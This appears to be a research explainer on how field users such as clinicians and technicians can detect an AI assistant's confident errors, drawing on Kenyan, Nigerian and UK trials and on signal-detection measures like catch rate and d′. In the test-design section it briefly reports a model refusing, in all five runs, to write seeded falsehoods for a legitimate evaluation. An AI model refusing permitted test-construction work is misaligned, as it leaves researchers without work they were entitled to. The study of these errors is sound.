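# What users need to know to catch an AI assistant's errors in high-stakes fieldwork

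## Confident errors, automation bias and the conditions of fieldwork

An AI assistant is a system that gives a user advice or answers during a task. It is usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of writing. Health workers, technicians, farm advisers and soldiers now consult AI assistants in places where there is nobody else to ask. A *field user* is someone who acts on an assistant's advice on site, with limited time, equipment and access to experts. The advice is right often enough to be useful. A *confident error* is a wrong answer stated as confidently as a right one, and the field user is often the last person who can catch it.

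In 2024, at a primary care clinic in Nairobi, an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model flagged a patient's blood oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. Nairobi lies at about 1,800 metres, where air pressure is lower and healthy people carry slightly less oxygen in their blood than at sea level, so 95% is unremarkable. To dismiss the warning, the clinician had to know that the normal range changes with altitude, and roughly what it is in Nairobi. It would also have helped to suspect that the assistant was applying a range for a lower altitude. Even a careful rereading of the answer would not have revealed the error, because the wording contained no visible mistake.

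The same assistant expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". Whoever typed the abbreviation can easily catch this error because they know what they meant.

Both cases come from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), in which a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who are not physicians but may diagnose and prescribe independently, staffed the clinics and could press a button to get the assistant's comments on their notes. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers and rated 37 of these a major safety concern. Judging by the final notes, clinicians adopted this advice in more than half of the 115 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Some of them might have made the same mistake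 without the assistant, and the notes are not enough to rule this out. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to discount evidence against it. It can lead to a *commission error*, in which the user acts on wrong advice, or to an *omission error*, in which the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Giving the Nairobi patient oxygen because of the warning would have been a commission error.

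Omissions are harder to picture and probably harder to catch. In another of the Kenyan consultations, the assistant commented on a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen and did not mention a pregnancy test. A pregnancy outside the womb can cause this pain and can be fatal. An answer like this may contain no false statement to dispute, so the user has to notice what is missing. The panel found that 37 of the 115 harmful answers left out a critical diagnosis.

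Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran flight simulations in which an automated aid monitored the flight and was usually correct. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to announce and that participants without it mostly caught. Many also followed a wrong prompt even though their instruments did not support it. Both professional pilots and students made both kinds of error.

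Automation bias has two standard explanations. One is that people save effort. Checking a gauge takes attention, and the aid has nearly always been right, so they gradually come to rely on its message instead. The other is that people believe the machine is more likely to be right than they are, so they doubt their own observation when it conflicts with the output. A reminder to check may help people who skip the check but do nothing for those who see the conflict and side with the machine. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of community health workers in rural India, cites earlier evidence that these workers may defer to AI output even when it is incorrect.

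Some errors blamed on bias may happen because the user does not know the fact in question. A clinician who has never learned how altitude affects oxygen levels would follow the Nairobi warning however carefully they thought about it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that knowledge gaps and cognitive biases contribute about equally to diagnostic failure, and that training aimed only at removing bias has had inconsistent results. That literature covers diagnosis in general, with or without an assistant, but it gives reason to doubt that vigilance alone is enough.

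*Overreliance* means following advice one should reject, whatever the cause. *Underreliance*, rejecting advice one should follow, also does damage. In 2025 the same clinic network hosted a randomized trial of a later version of the assistant, which raised a red alert when the clinician's notes seemed to contain something incorrect or harmful. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had experts review 1,000 of these alerts. The experts judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified.

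Users in these clinics let harmful advice through in 2024, and a year later users in the same clinics passed over a good deal of sound advice. One review sampled all answers and the other sampled red alerts, so their results should not be offset against each other. But a course that only made these clinicians more suspicious would probably have made the second problem worse. Evaluations therefore need to measure how well users tell right advice from wrong, as well as how many errors they catch.

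Automation bias has become a concern well beyond aviation. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes it as one of the risks that general-purpose AI poses to human autonomy.

### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

People are fairly good at spotting a poor human adviser from hesitation, vagueness, misused jargon or a botched easy question. These signs work because a person takes years to become fluent in a technical vocabulary and usually learns the facts along the way. A language model produces the correct vocabulary, orderly paragraphs and measured tone by the same process whether its facts are right or wrong, so its fluency doesn't show that they are right. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines hallucination as plausible but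 nonfactual content, and adds that it frequently comes without any indication that the model has made it up.

In the Kenyan review, physicians rated the assistant's communication adequate or effective in 1,459 of the 1,469 answers. Even if all ten poorly worded answers were also harmful, at least 105 of the 115 harmful answers were communicated adequately or better. The panel also found 1,455 answers fully or mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the harmful answers met that standard. The dangerous recommendation was generally part of an otherwise sound answer. A user who checked two or three statements, found them correct and trusted the rest would have missed it.

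*Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that the chatbot Doubao was asked whether a patient can take the HIV drug rilpivirine with antacids. It advised a gap of two hours, but clinical guidelines require four. Two hours sounds reasonable, so only someone who knows the correct figure, or can look it up, has grounds to object.

An AI assistant's track record is also a weaker guide than a colleague's. A doctor who can make a difficult diagnosis can presumably count tablets. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current AI systems "jagged" because in early 2026 leading models could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or reason about physical space. Newer models have surely closed some of these gaps, but users still can't assume that an assistant that gets a hard question right will get an easier one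 right.

An assistant also differs from the equipment that field users already know how to distrust. Sánchez points out that a laboratory analyser or a monitor supplies data for the clinician to interpret, whereas an AI system supplies the interpretation. A wrong interpretation comes with no warning sign like the jumpy or absurd number that a loose oximeter probe gives.

### How often current models guess

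A model could avoid many confident errors by saying that it does not know. Leading models vary widely in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 open-answer questions in fields including health, law and engineering, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

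Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The 59% is therefore not the share of all answers that are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. It describes how a model responds when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, so even a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate.

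For a user the more useful number is the chance that an answer, once given, is wrong. For three of the models it follows by arithmetic from the published rates, accuracy figures and net scores (correct answers minus wrong ones). Out of 100 questions, rounded:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
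| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three, but about one in five of its full answers is wrong. Argon fully answers only half the questions, and about one in 25 of those answers is wrong. The better choice for a field user depends on what the user can do with an "I don't know", which is more useful to a nurse who can phone a doctor than to one who can't.

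These percentages do not show how often an assistant will be wrong in a clinic or a workshop. The test is deliberately hard, and its latest version dropped questions that had become too easy. It also measures recall without search tools (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), whereas a well-built field assistant may be able to consult the relevant manual or guideline. Figures from different tests are not comparable either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis's test put the same model's rate at about 50%.

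The rate also does not fall steadily from one model to the next. It dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a slightly revised test. An update may change the model behaviour that an organisation has prepared its users for.

The test also doesn't cover the kind of error described at the start of this section. A model may well have learned that normal oxygen saturation falls with altitude and still fail to apply that to the patient in question.

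### What sets fieldwork apart

Field users often cannot search for a second source, ask a colleague or postpone the decision, as someone at an office desk usually can. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, which had to cover both the patient and the software. Clinical officers there hold a three-year diploma and often face difficult decisions with no senior to consult. The region has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the average OECD country.

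The assistant has only what the user types, which may not be much under time pressure. In the earlier Kenyan study, the panel judged 341 of the 1,469 initial notes totally inadequate or in need of significant improvement. Gaps in a note can lead to confident errors. In one case the clinician had recorded nothing about hydration, and the assistant stated that there were no signs of dehydration. A busy reader could easily mistake that for something the clinician had found.

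When equipment is missing, the assistant may recommend a test that nobody on site can run, and the user can't use that test to check the assistant's answer. Weak connections similarly make it harder to get a second opinion. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) describes a Kenyan service that receives 15,000 questions a day by text message, many from women with no search engine at hand. Although these women are patients rather than field workers, a health worker with the same phone would have just as little to compare an answer with.

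The field user's one advantage over the assistant is being there. A nurse can see that a child is listless, a technician can smell burnt insulation, and a farm adviser can check the underside of a leaf. The assistant has none of this information unless somebody reports it. A user with far less general knowledge than the assistant may still know the one fact that proves it wrong, but will catch the error only by realising that the fact matters.

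Most of the measured evidence on whether people catch an assistant's errors is medical. Much of it comes from vignettes, written cases that participants judge with no patient present, and from older models such as GPT-4o. The Kenyan studies observed real consultations, but in urban clinics with cloud-based records and a working connection. The basic mechanisms, saved effort and misplaced deference, appeared in cockpits long before they appeared in clinics, so they very likely operate in workshops and on farms too. The rates at which people catch errors may differ, however, because some errors show up sooner than others. A technician with a wrong wiring diagram may learn of the error when the pump fails to start, and can try again. A clinician who sends the wrong patient home may never hear about it, and an adviser who recommends the wrong seed waits a season to find out.

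## Measuring whether users catch errors

The final notes in the Kenyan review could not show how many of the harmful plans came from the assistant. To find out, an evaluator needs to know what the assistant advised, whether the advice was right, and what each user would have done without it. It is best to collect this information before anyone runs a course or redesigns the assistant, because afterwards there is no baseline.

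### Setting up the test

Testing whether users catch errors requires a set of wrong answers. An organisation can take these from its assistant's logs, which contain errors its users really face, but finding enough may take months. The alternative is the *seeded error*, a wrong answer that someone inserts on purpose to test or train users.

Asking the assistant to write the errors may not work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a commercial test of AI skills that they are developing. They instructed a current model to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. Their software now inserts errors after the model has replied. These errors imitate common faults in machine-written summaries, namely statements with no basis in the source and omissions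 of relevant content. A clinic or workshop would do better to copy mistakes its own assistant has made, such as giving an oxygen range for the wrong altitude.

The test also needs correct statements, including some that look odd. Peh and colleagues include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, because otherwise a user could score well by objecting to anything unfamiliar.

An expert then has to determine the correct answers without seeing the assistant's, because reading those first can bias the expert in the same way as the user. If a laboratory result or meter reading is available, it is better than an expert's judgment.

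Users should have the same resources in the test as on site. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a draft containing errors along with the source document, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A user who can have a model check the draft this way at a desk may get a perfect score without judging anything, then go to work somewhere with no connection and no source document. Taking away a manual that users normally carry would understate how well they catch errors on site.

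In the test, the user writes down a decision, sees the AI's advice and decides again. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets of people working with AI advice and counted only the cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice. When the two already agree, the case doesn't show whether the person can judge the advice. But if they agree on a wrong decision, the error still reaches the patient or the machine, so an evaluator should count those cases too, but separately.

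Writing down a first decision may itself make people more careful. If they don't normally do this at work, the evaluator can instead give a comparable group the same cases without advice and compare the two groups' decisions. Berger and colleagues did this for the datasets that contained no first decisions.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

The *catch rate* is the share of an assistant's wrong recommendations that the user rejects or corrects. The *false rejection rate* is the share of its right recommendations that the user rejects. Neither rate means much alone. Suppose a technician receives 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and rejects 16 of the wrong ones and 64 of the 80 right ones. The catch rate is 80%, but the false rejection rate is also 80%, so the technician did no better than someone rejecting 80% of the recommendations at random.

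Published figures often have a different denominator. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. The important question was whether the share lay above or below 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted decisions, experts switched to the AI's side of that line, 38 times from right to wrong and 29 times from wrong to right.

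The study reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 cases). The 560 include every case in which the AI was right, so the rate doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. Calculating a catch rate would require the number of times an expert who was initially right received wrong advice. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth overall with the AI's help, so average accuracy would not have revealed the automation bias.

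### Discrimination

*Discrimination* is how much better than chance a user tells right advice from wrong, regardless of how readily the user accepts advice in general. Researchers usually measure it using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators trying to tell faint echoes from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems in general as a signal detection task.

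The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary along a bell curve, but right recommendations leave a better impression on average. The user follows any recommendation whose impression clears some threshold. The distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

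d′ = z(follow rate for right advice) − z(follow rate for wrong advice)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%. A user who follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of 2. A user who follows 16% of both has the same 84% catch rate but a d′ of 0. A user with a d′ of 1 who saw one right and one wrong recommendation side by side would find the right one more convincing about 76% of the time.

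The formula doesn't work when a user follows all or none of the advice, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to the number followed and one to the total, so 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21.

The threshold has its own measure, c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. A positive c means that the user leans towards rejecting advice. The best threshold depends on how often the assistant is wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula:

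β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of accepting right advice + cost of rejecting it) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing it)]

β* is how strong the evidence of an error should be before the user rejects the advice. If nine recommendations in ten are right and both kinds of mistake matter equally, β* is 9: the user should reject only when the signs are nine times as typical of wrong advice as of right advice. If it matters nine times as much to handle wrong advice correctly, β* falls to 1. A warning about the stakes can reasonably move a user's threshold in this way, but it does nothing for d′.

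Thresholds can also shift unnoticed. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw an AI's recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those who worked without AI. Neither accuracy nor d′, which here measured skill at the puzzle itself, differed significantly between the groups. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden the change in the kind of mistakes people made.

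People tend to be poor at telling right AI advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets covering 1,229 people and more than 41,000 decisions. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.43. Most of the advice came from older systems that only sort cases into categories, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well users of a conversational assistant would do.

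### How many errors a test needs

A test with few seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of the rate at which users catch them. With 50 seeded errors and a true catch rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about ±14 percentage points. With 200 errors, it is about ±7 points.

Measuring a change in the catch rate takes more errors than measuring the rate once. If an evaluator uses 50 errors before a course and 50 different ones after it, the margin of error on the change is about ±20 points, so even a useful improvement could go undetected. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% takes roughly 170 errors in each round. The margin on d′ is also wide, at about ±0.5 with 50 wrong and 50 right recommendations and follow rates near 50%.

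These margins are accurate only if every answer is independent. But one person's answers resemble each other, and so do different people's answers to the same error, so the real margins are wider. Peh and colleagues also cite earlier research on performance tests, which found that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. It is therefore better to test many users on many different errors than to give everyone the same five.

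Certifying an individual is even harder, because someone who catches five errors out of five could, at the usual 95% confidence, still be missing up to 45% of errors in the long run.

Test designers must also weigh how many of the recommendations should be wrong. If the assistant errs once in ten cases at work, a realistic test with 50 errors needs 500 cases. Making half the answers wrong cuts the test to 100 cases, but users may notice the high error rate and become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary day.

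### The Nigerian trial

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, followed most of this procedure with real patients. From January to May 2025, 21 community health extension workers saw 660 patients at two private clinics in the city of Kano. These workers hold a three-year diploma and may be the only clinicians a patient sees in rural areas.

The worker examined the patient and drafted a plan with diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. The clinic's record system sent the draft to a language model, which returned comments, and the worker then wrote a second plan. A physician independently examined the same patient, wrote their own plan and gave the actual treatment. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Finally, the physician rated the worker's two plans without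 being told which was which.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) registered this design in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* before the trial began. Until 25 February, a software fault always showed physicians the unassisted plan first, so the analysis of their ratings covers only the 491 patients who came later.

In response to the feedback, the workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and test orders for 33%, but the plans hardly improved. Physicians found an error in 64% of the first plans, and the rate for the second plans was 0.9 percentage points lower, well within the range of chance. Slightly fewer plans lacked a needed medication, but slightly more contained a useless test.

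The laboratory results were mixed too. After the feedback, workers dropped some needless malaria tests. They also added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each came back positive. Roughly 11% of the adults screened for anaemia had it, so the extra tests found it at a lower rate than testing everyone would have.

To find out how workers had filtered the advice, Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to split the feedback into separate recommendations. GPT-5 labelled whether each recommendation would move the worker's plan closer to or further from the physician's, and whether the worker had followed it. Every recommendation in this count proposed a change to the worker's draft, so all of them were disagreements as Berger and colleagues use the term.

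If we use closeness to the physician's plan as the measure of correctness, the assistant made 1.980 right recommendations per patient, and workers followed 0.739 of them, or 37%. It made 1.324 wrong recommendations per patient, and workers followed 0.444 of them, or 34%. Another 0.453 per patient had no clear direction. The z-scores of the two rates are −0.32 and −0.43, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.1.

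The published averages allow the same calculation for each kind of recommendation:

| Kind of recommendation | Right: followed | Wrong: followed | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% | 66% | 63% | 0.10 |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | 65% | 48% | 0.43 |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | 55% | 52% | 0.08 |
| General advice to the patient | 34% | 11% | 89% | 66% | 0.78 |
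| History and examination | 24% | 23% | 77% | 76% | 0.05 |

The workers rejected 66% of the wrong recommendations, but they also rejected most of the right ones, so the catch rate alone is weak evidence that they could tell the two apart. With a d′ of 0.1, a worker comparing a right recommendation with a wrong one would prefer the right one about 53% of the time. In the paper's summary, 58% of the changes workers followed brought them closer to the physician, but 53% of all the changes the assistant proposed would have done so.

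The workers judged some kinds of advice better than others. They rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of wrong general advice, such as what to tell the patient about home care, but they also ignored two thirds of the correct pieces. Their judgement of prescriptions was about as good as the average in Berger and colleagues' datasets. They did little better than chance on laboratory tests and on suggestions to ask more questions or examine the patient further.

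The overall figure is low partly because of this mixture. Workers rarely followed recommendations about history and examination, which made up 37% of the right recommendations but only 17% of the wrong ones. This lowered the follow rate for right recommendations. A weighted average of the four d′ values is nearly 0.3, which is still low. An organisation that finds a poor overall score should break it down by type of recommendation before deciding what to teach.

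Chance also affects these estimates. With about 2,200 right and wrong recommendations, the margin on the overall d′ is roughly ±0.11, and it is wider if we account for similarities among each worker's decisions. The margin for general advice is around ±0.36 because that estimate includes only about 100 wrong recommendations. It is safe to conclude that workers told right from wrong recommendations better for general advice than for laboratory tests, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

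None of this covers errors of omission, because a user cannot reject advice that the assistant never gave. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on the same trial, reports 3.7 differences per patient between the worker's first plan and the physician's. The assistant had a pertinent suggestion for fewer than one in ten of these differences. The count is preliminary and hard to reconcile with the larger number of helpful suggestions on the same slides, but it suggests that the assistant did not address most of the gaps in these plans. A test can cover omissions by removing a necessary item from an otherwise sound answer and recording whether the user adds it.

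### Satisfaction, error reports and reviews of notes

An organisation that had only asked these workers about the assistant would have concluded that it was working well. They said it had helped them give better care in 95% of encounters and had made an error in 0.5%. At the end of their time in the study, 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice.

Workers reported few errors partly because of how the study collected the reports. A worker who answered yes had to describe the error in writing, which may have discouraged that answer at the end of a long consultation. In the exit survey, when asked only whether the assistant's feedback had contained errors, 10 of 18 agreed that it had. Even so, workers did not follow about two thirds of the wrong recommendations, yet reported almost none of them. They may have rejected much of the advice because it was inconvenient or unfamiliar, without deciding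 that it was wrong.

Reviews of written notes also gave more favorable results. Abaluck and colleagues had academic physicians assess the plans for 59 patients from the records alone. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the first plans, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the second plans. Physicians who had examined the same patients found errors in 93% of the first plans and an improvement of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

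The disagreement seems to be mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the assistant prompted workers to treat. The academic reviewers had more training and may have better understood the long-term benefit of treatment. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the treatment would work. The researchers picked these 59 cases because the first plan looked especially harmful or the rating had changed sharply, so the gap may be smaller among ordinary patients. Even so, a reviewer who has only the notes cannot see what the worker failed to write down.

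### How far to trust these figures

Poor notes might also explain the assistant's bad advice. To check, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the worker's record of symptoms and examination findings with the physician's, kept the worker's diagnoses and plan, and ran the assistant again. For laboratory tests, right recommendations rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and wrong ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Across all categories, the change was small, and the assistant still made more than one wrong recommendation per patient. The workers never saw this second set of comments, so it is unknown whether they would have judged them any better.

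The physician's plan is an imperfect standard. Among the 15 patients who tested positive for malaria, the workers' first plans had included a test for 13 and the physicians' plans for 9. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the physicians had asked for a test for only 4. If the assistant suggested a test for one of the other 45, that counts as a wrong recommendation. The d′ for laboratory tests is therefore the least reliable in the table.

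GPT-5's labels add more uncertainty. The earlier analysis on the slides found 2.8 suggested changes per patient, against 3.8 in the paper, from the same feedback. Random labelling mistakes make right and wrong advice look more alike than they are, which pushes d′ towards zero. But d′ would probably be low even without these mistakes. If a fifth of the recommendations in each group belonged in the other, the true gap in follow rates would be about 6 points instead of 4, and d′ would still be below 0.2.

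A label can also leave out details of a decision. In one case, the assistant advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria. Someone should read a sample of the decisions before trusting any automatic count.

The workers knew that nobody would carry out their plans, which may have made them less careful. But the researchers had told them that the feedback could be flawed and that they should adopt only what they agreed with, which is more warning than many users get. The trial took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, and Sautmann and colleagues note that the clinics' workers were better trained than average.

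Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so a current one would probably give the same workers fewer wrong recommendations, though the remaining errors might be harder to spot. Because d′ depends on the users, the assistant and the task, an organisation has to measure it again when any of these changes.

The method will work outside medicine, but the correct answers to check against may be easier or harder to get. A repair depot can have a senior technician diagnose the same machine independently and then see whether the repair holds. A farm advisory service cannot wait a season for each answer, so it would have to build its test from past cases with known outcomes.

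## Finding where an error gets past the user

A low catch rate doesn't show why users let errors through. An organisation that looks only at final decisions may pay for a course in critical thinking when its users already suspected the advice but had no way to check it. To choose a remedy, it has to follow individual pieces of advice from the user's first words to the assistant through to the final decision.

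Using the assistant on a case involves five steps: the user describes the case, the assistant answers, and the user doubts the answer or doesn't, checks it, and acts. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from the Kenyan clinics in which all five went well. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. His heart rate was high, and the assistant showed an alert to check his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

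Njeri made the error here and the advice was right, but wrong advice goes through the same steps. If the alert had been mistaken, the stethoscope would probably have revealed that too. If nobody had entered the heart rate, the assistant would have had little reason to mention the heart.

### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines three terms for how a user responds to an assistant's answer. *Skepticism* means recognising that the answer may be inaccurate or need checking. *Verification* means checking it against at least one other source. *Reliance* is whether the answer affects the user's decision. The paper also separates attempted from successful verification, because a user may look something up and still miss the error.

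A technician may suspect that an AI assistant's torque setting is wrong but use it anyway because there is no manual to check. A nurse may check the assistant's dose against an old guideline that contains the same mistake. A third user may never doubt the assistant's answer. All three make the same decision, to act on wrong advice, but the technician needs a manual, the nurse needs a newer guideline and the third user needs a reason to doubt the answer.

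Research rarely separates users who trust an assistant's wrong answer from users who suspect it but have no way to act on their suspicion. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' main table, all examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism, but none examined both verification and skepticism. Many of the experiments tried to make people more doubtful and then recorded only whether they followed the advice. When people still followed it, the result doesn't show whether they trusted or suspected it.

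Some users doubt an error but accept it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues summarise an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who planted plausible misinformation in a model's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The people who relied on the model too much often pasted in whole paragraphs and did not try to understand the task first. They also accepted misinformation after visibly hesitating over it.

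A user may doubt an answer because something in it looks wrong, as when the Kenyan assistant turned "fair general condition" into a circumcision. A user may also doubt it because they know that answers of that kind are often wrong, and only this second kind of doubt could have helped with the oxygen reading in Nairobi. Blanchard and colleagues found no study comparing risky subject matter with safer subject matter, so nobody has shown how much this knowledge makes people look harder.

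An evaluator can observe checking fairly easily by logging whether users open the guideline, take a measurement or revise their answer. Doubt is harder to record, because asking "do you trust this?" after every answer will create doubt. It is better to ask about a few cases afterwards.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows how much information is lost along the way. Each of 1,298 adults in the UK received up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

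Participants discussed the case with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which model they had. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or Britain's National Health Service website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Conversation with a user contained one | User's final answer contained one |
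|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The models alone succeeded in 94.9% of cases on average, but the conversations contained a relevant condition in about 69%. So roughly 26 cases in every 100 went wrong between the scenario and the conversation, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer.

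The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants. There was no significant difference in choosing the level of care. The models alone chose the correct level in 56.3% of cases and users in fewer than 44.2%. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions, and nine never did. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

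One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The written scenario included all of this, but the participant apparently didn't realise that it mattered.

The comparison with the models' solo performance exaggerates this problem somewhat, because the researchers directly asked the models to name conditions, whereas a user might ask only what to do next. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

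The assistants also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

Sometimes the user's description was incomplete and the AI's answer was also wrong. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The omission may explain the different advice, but the symptoms both users reported can also indicate meningitis, so the advice to rest was dangerous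 even given the incomplete description.

The second loss happened after the assistant had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users hardly filtered what they read. The trial did not record whether they had doubts or tried to check. Two users said the model's manner influenced their choice, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

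The participants were members of the public, and a trained health worker would be more likely to know that a sudden headache is an alarming sign. But the participants had every fact in writing, while a field user has to notice the facts first. A technician may report that a motor trips its breaker without having noticed that this only happens when the motor is warm.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. But the models tested already named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases, so greater medical knowledge alone could not have closed much of the gap. To close it, a newer assistant would have to get better at asking for missing facts and making the important suggestion stand out.

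An organisation can't find these failures by having a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this, and the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their performance on a scenario did not predict how well real people did on it. Exam questions were also a poor guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

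### How some users recovered

Some participants steered the conversation away from a mistake. In a scenario about renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Another participant seems to have deliberately held back some information, then used it to test the conditions the model suggested.

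Bean and colleagues do not say how many users recovered in this way, and they did not test what made it possible. Most likely, these users compared the answer with the facts of the case. Someone who knows where the pain is can object to a diagnosis that puts it somewhere else, even if they know little medicine. The chat also let users reply and get a new answer, which a printed instruction or a one-way alert would not have allowed.

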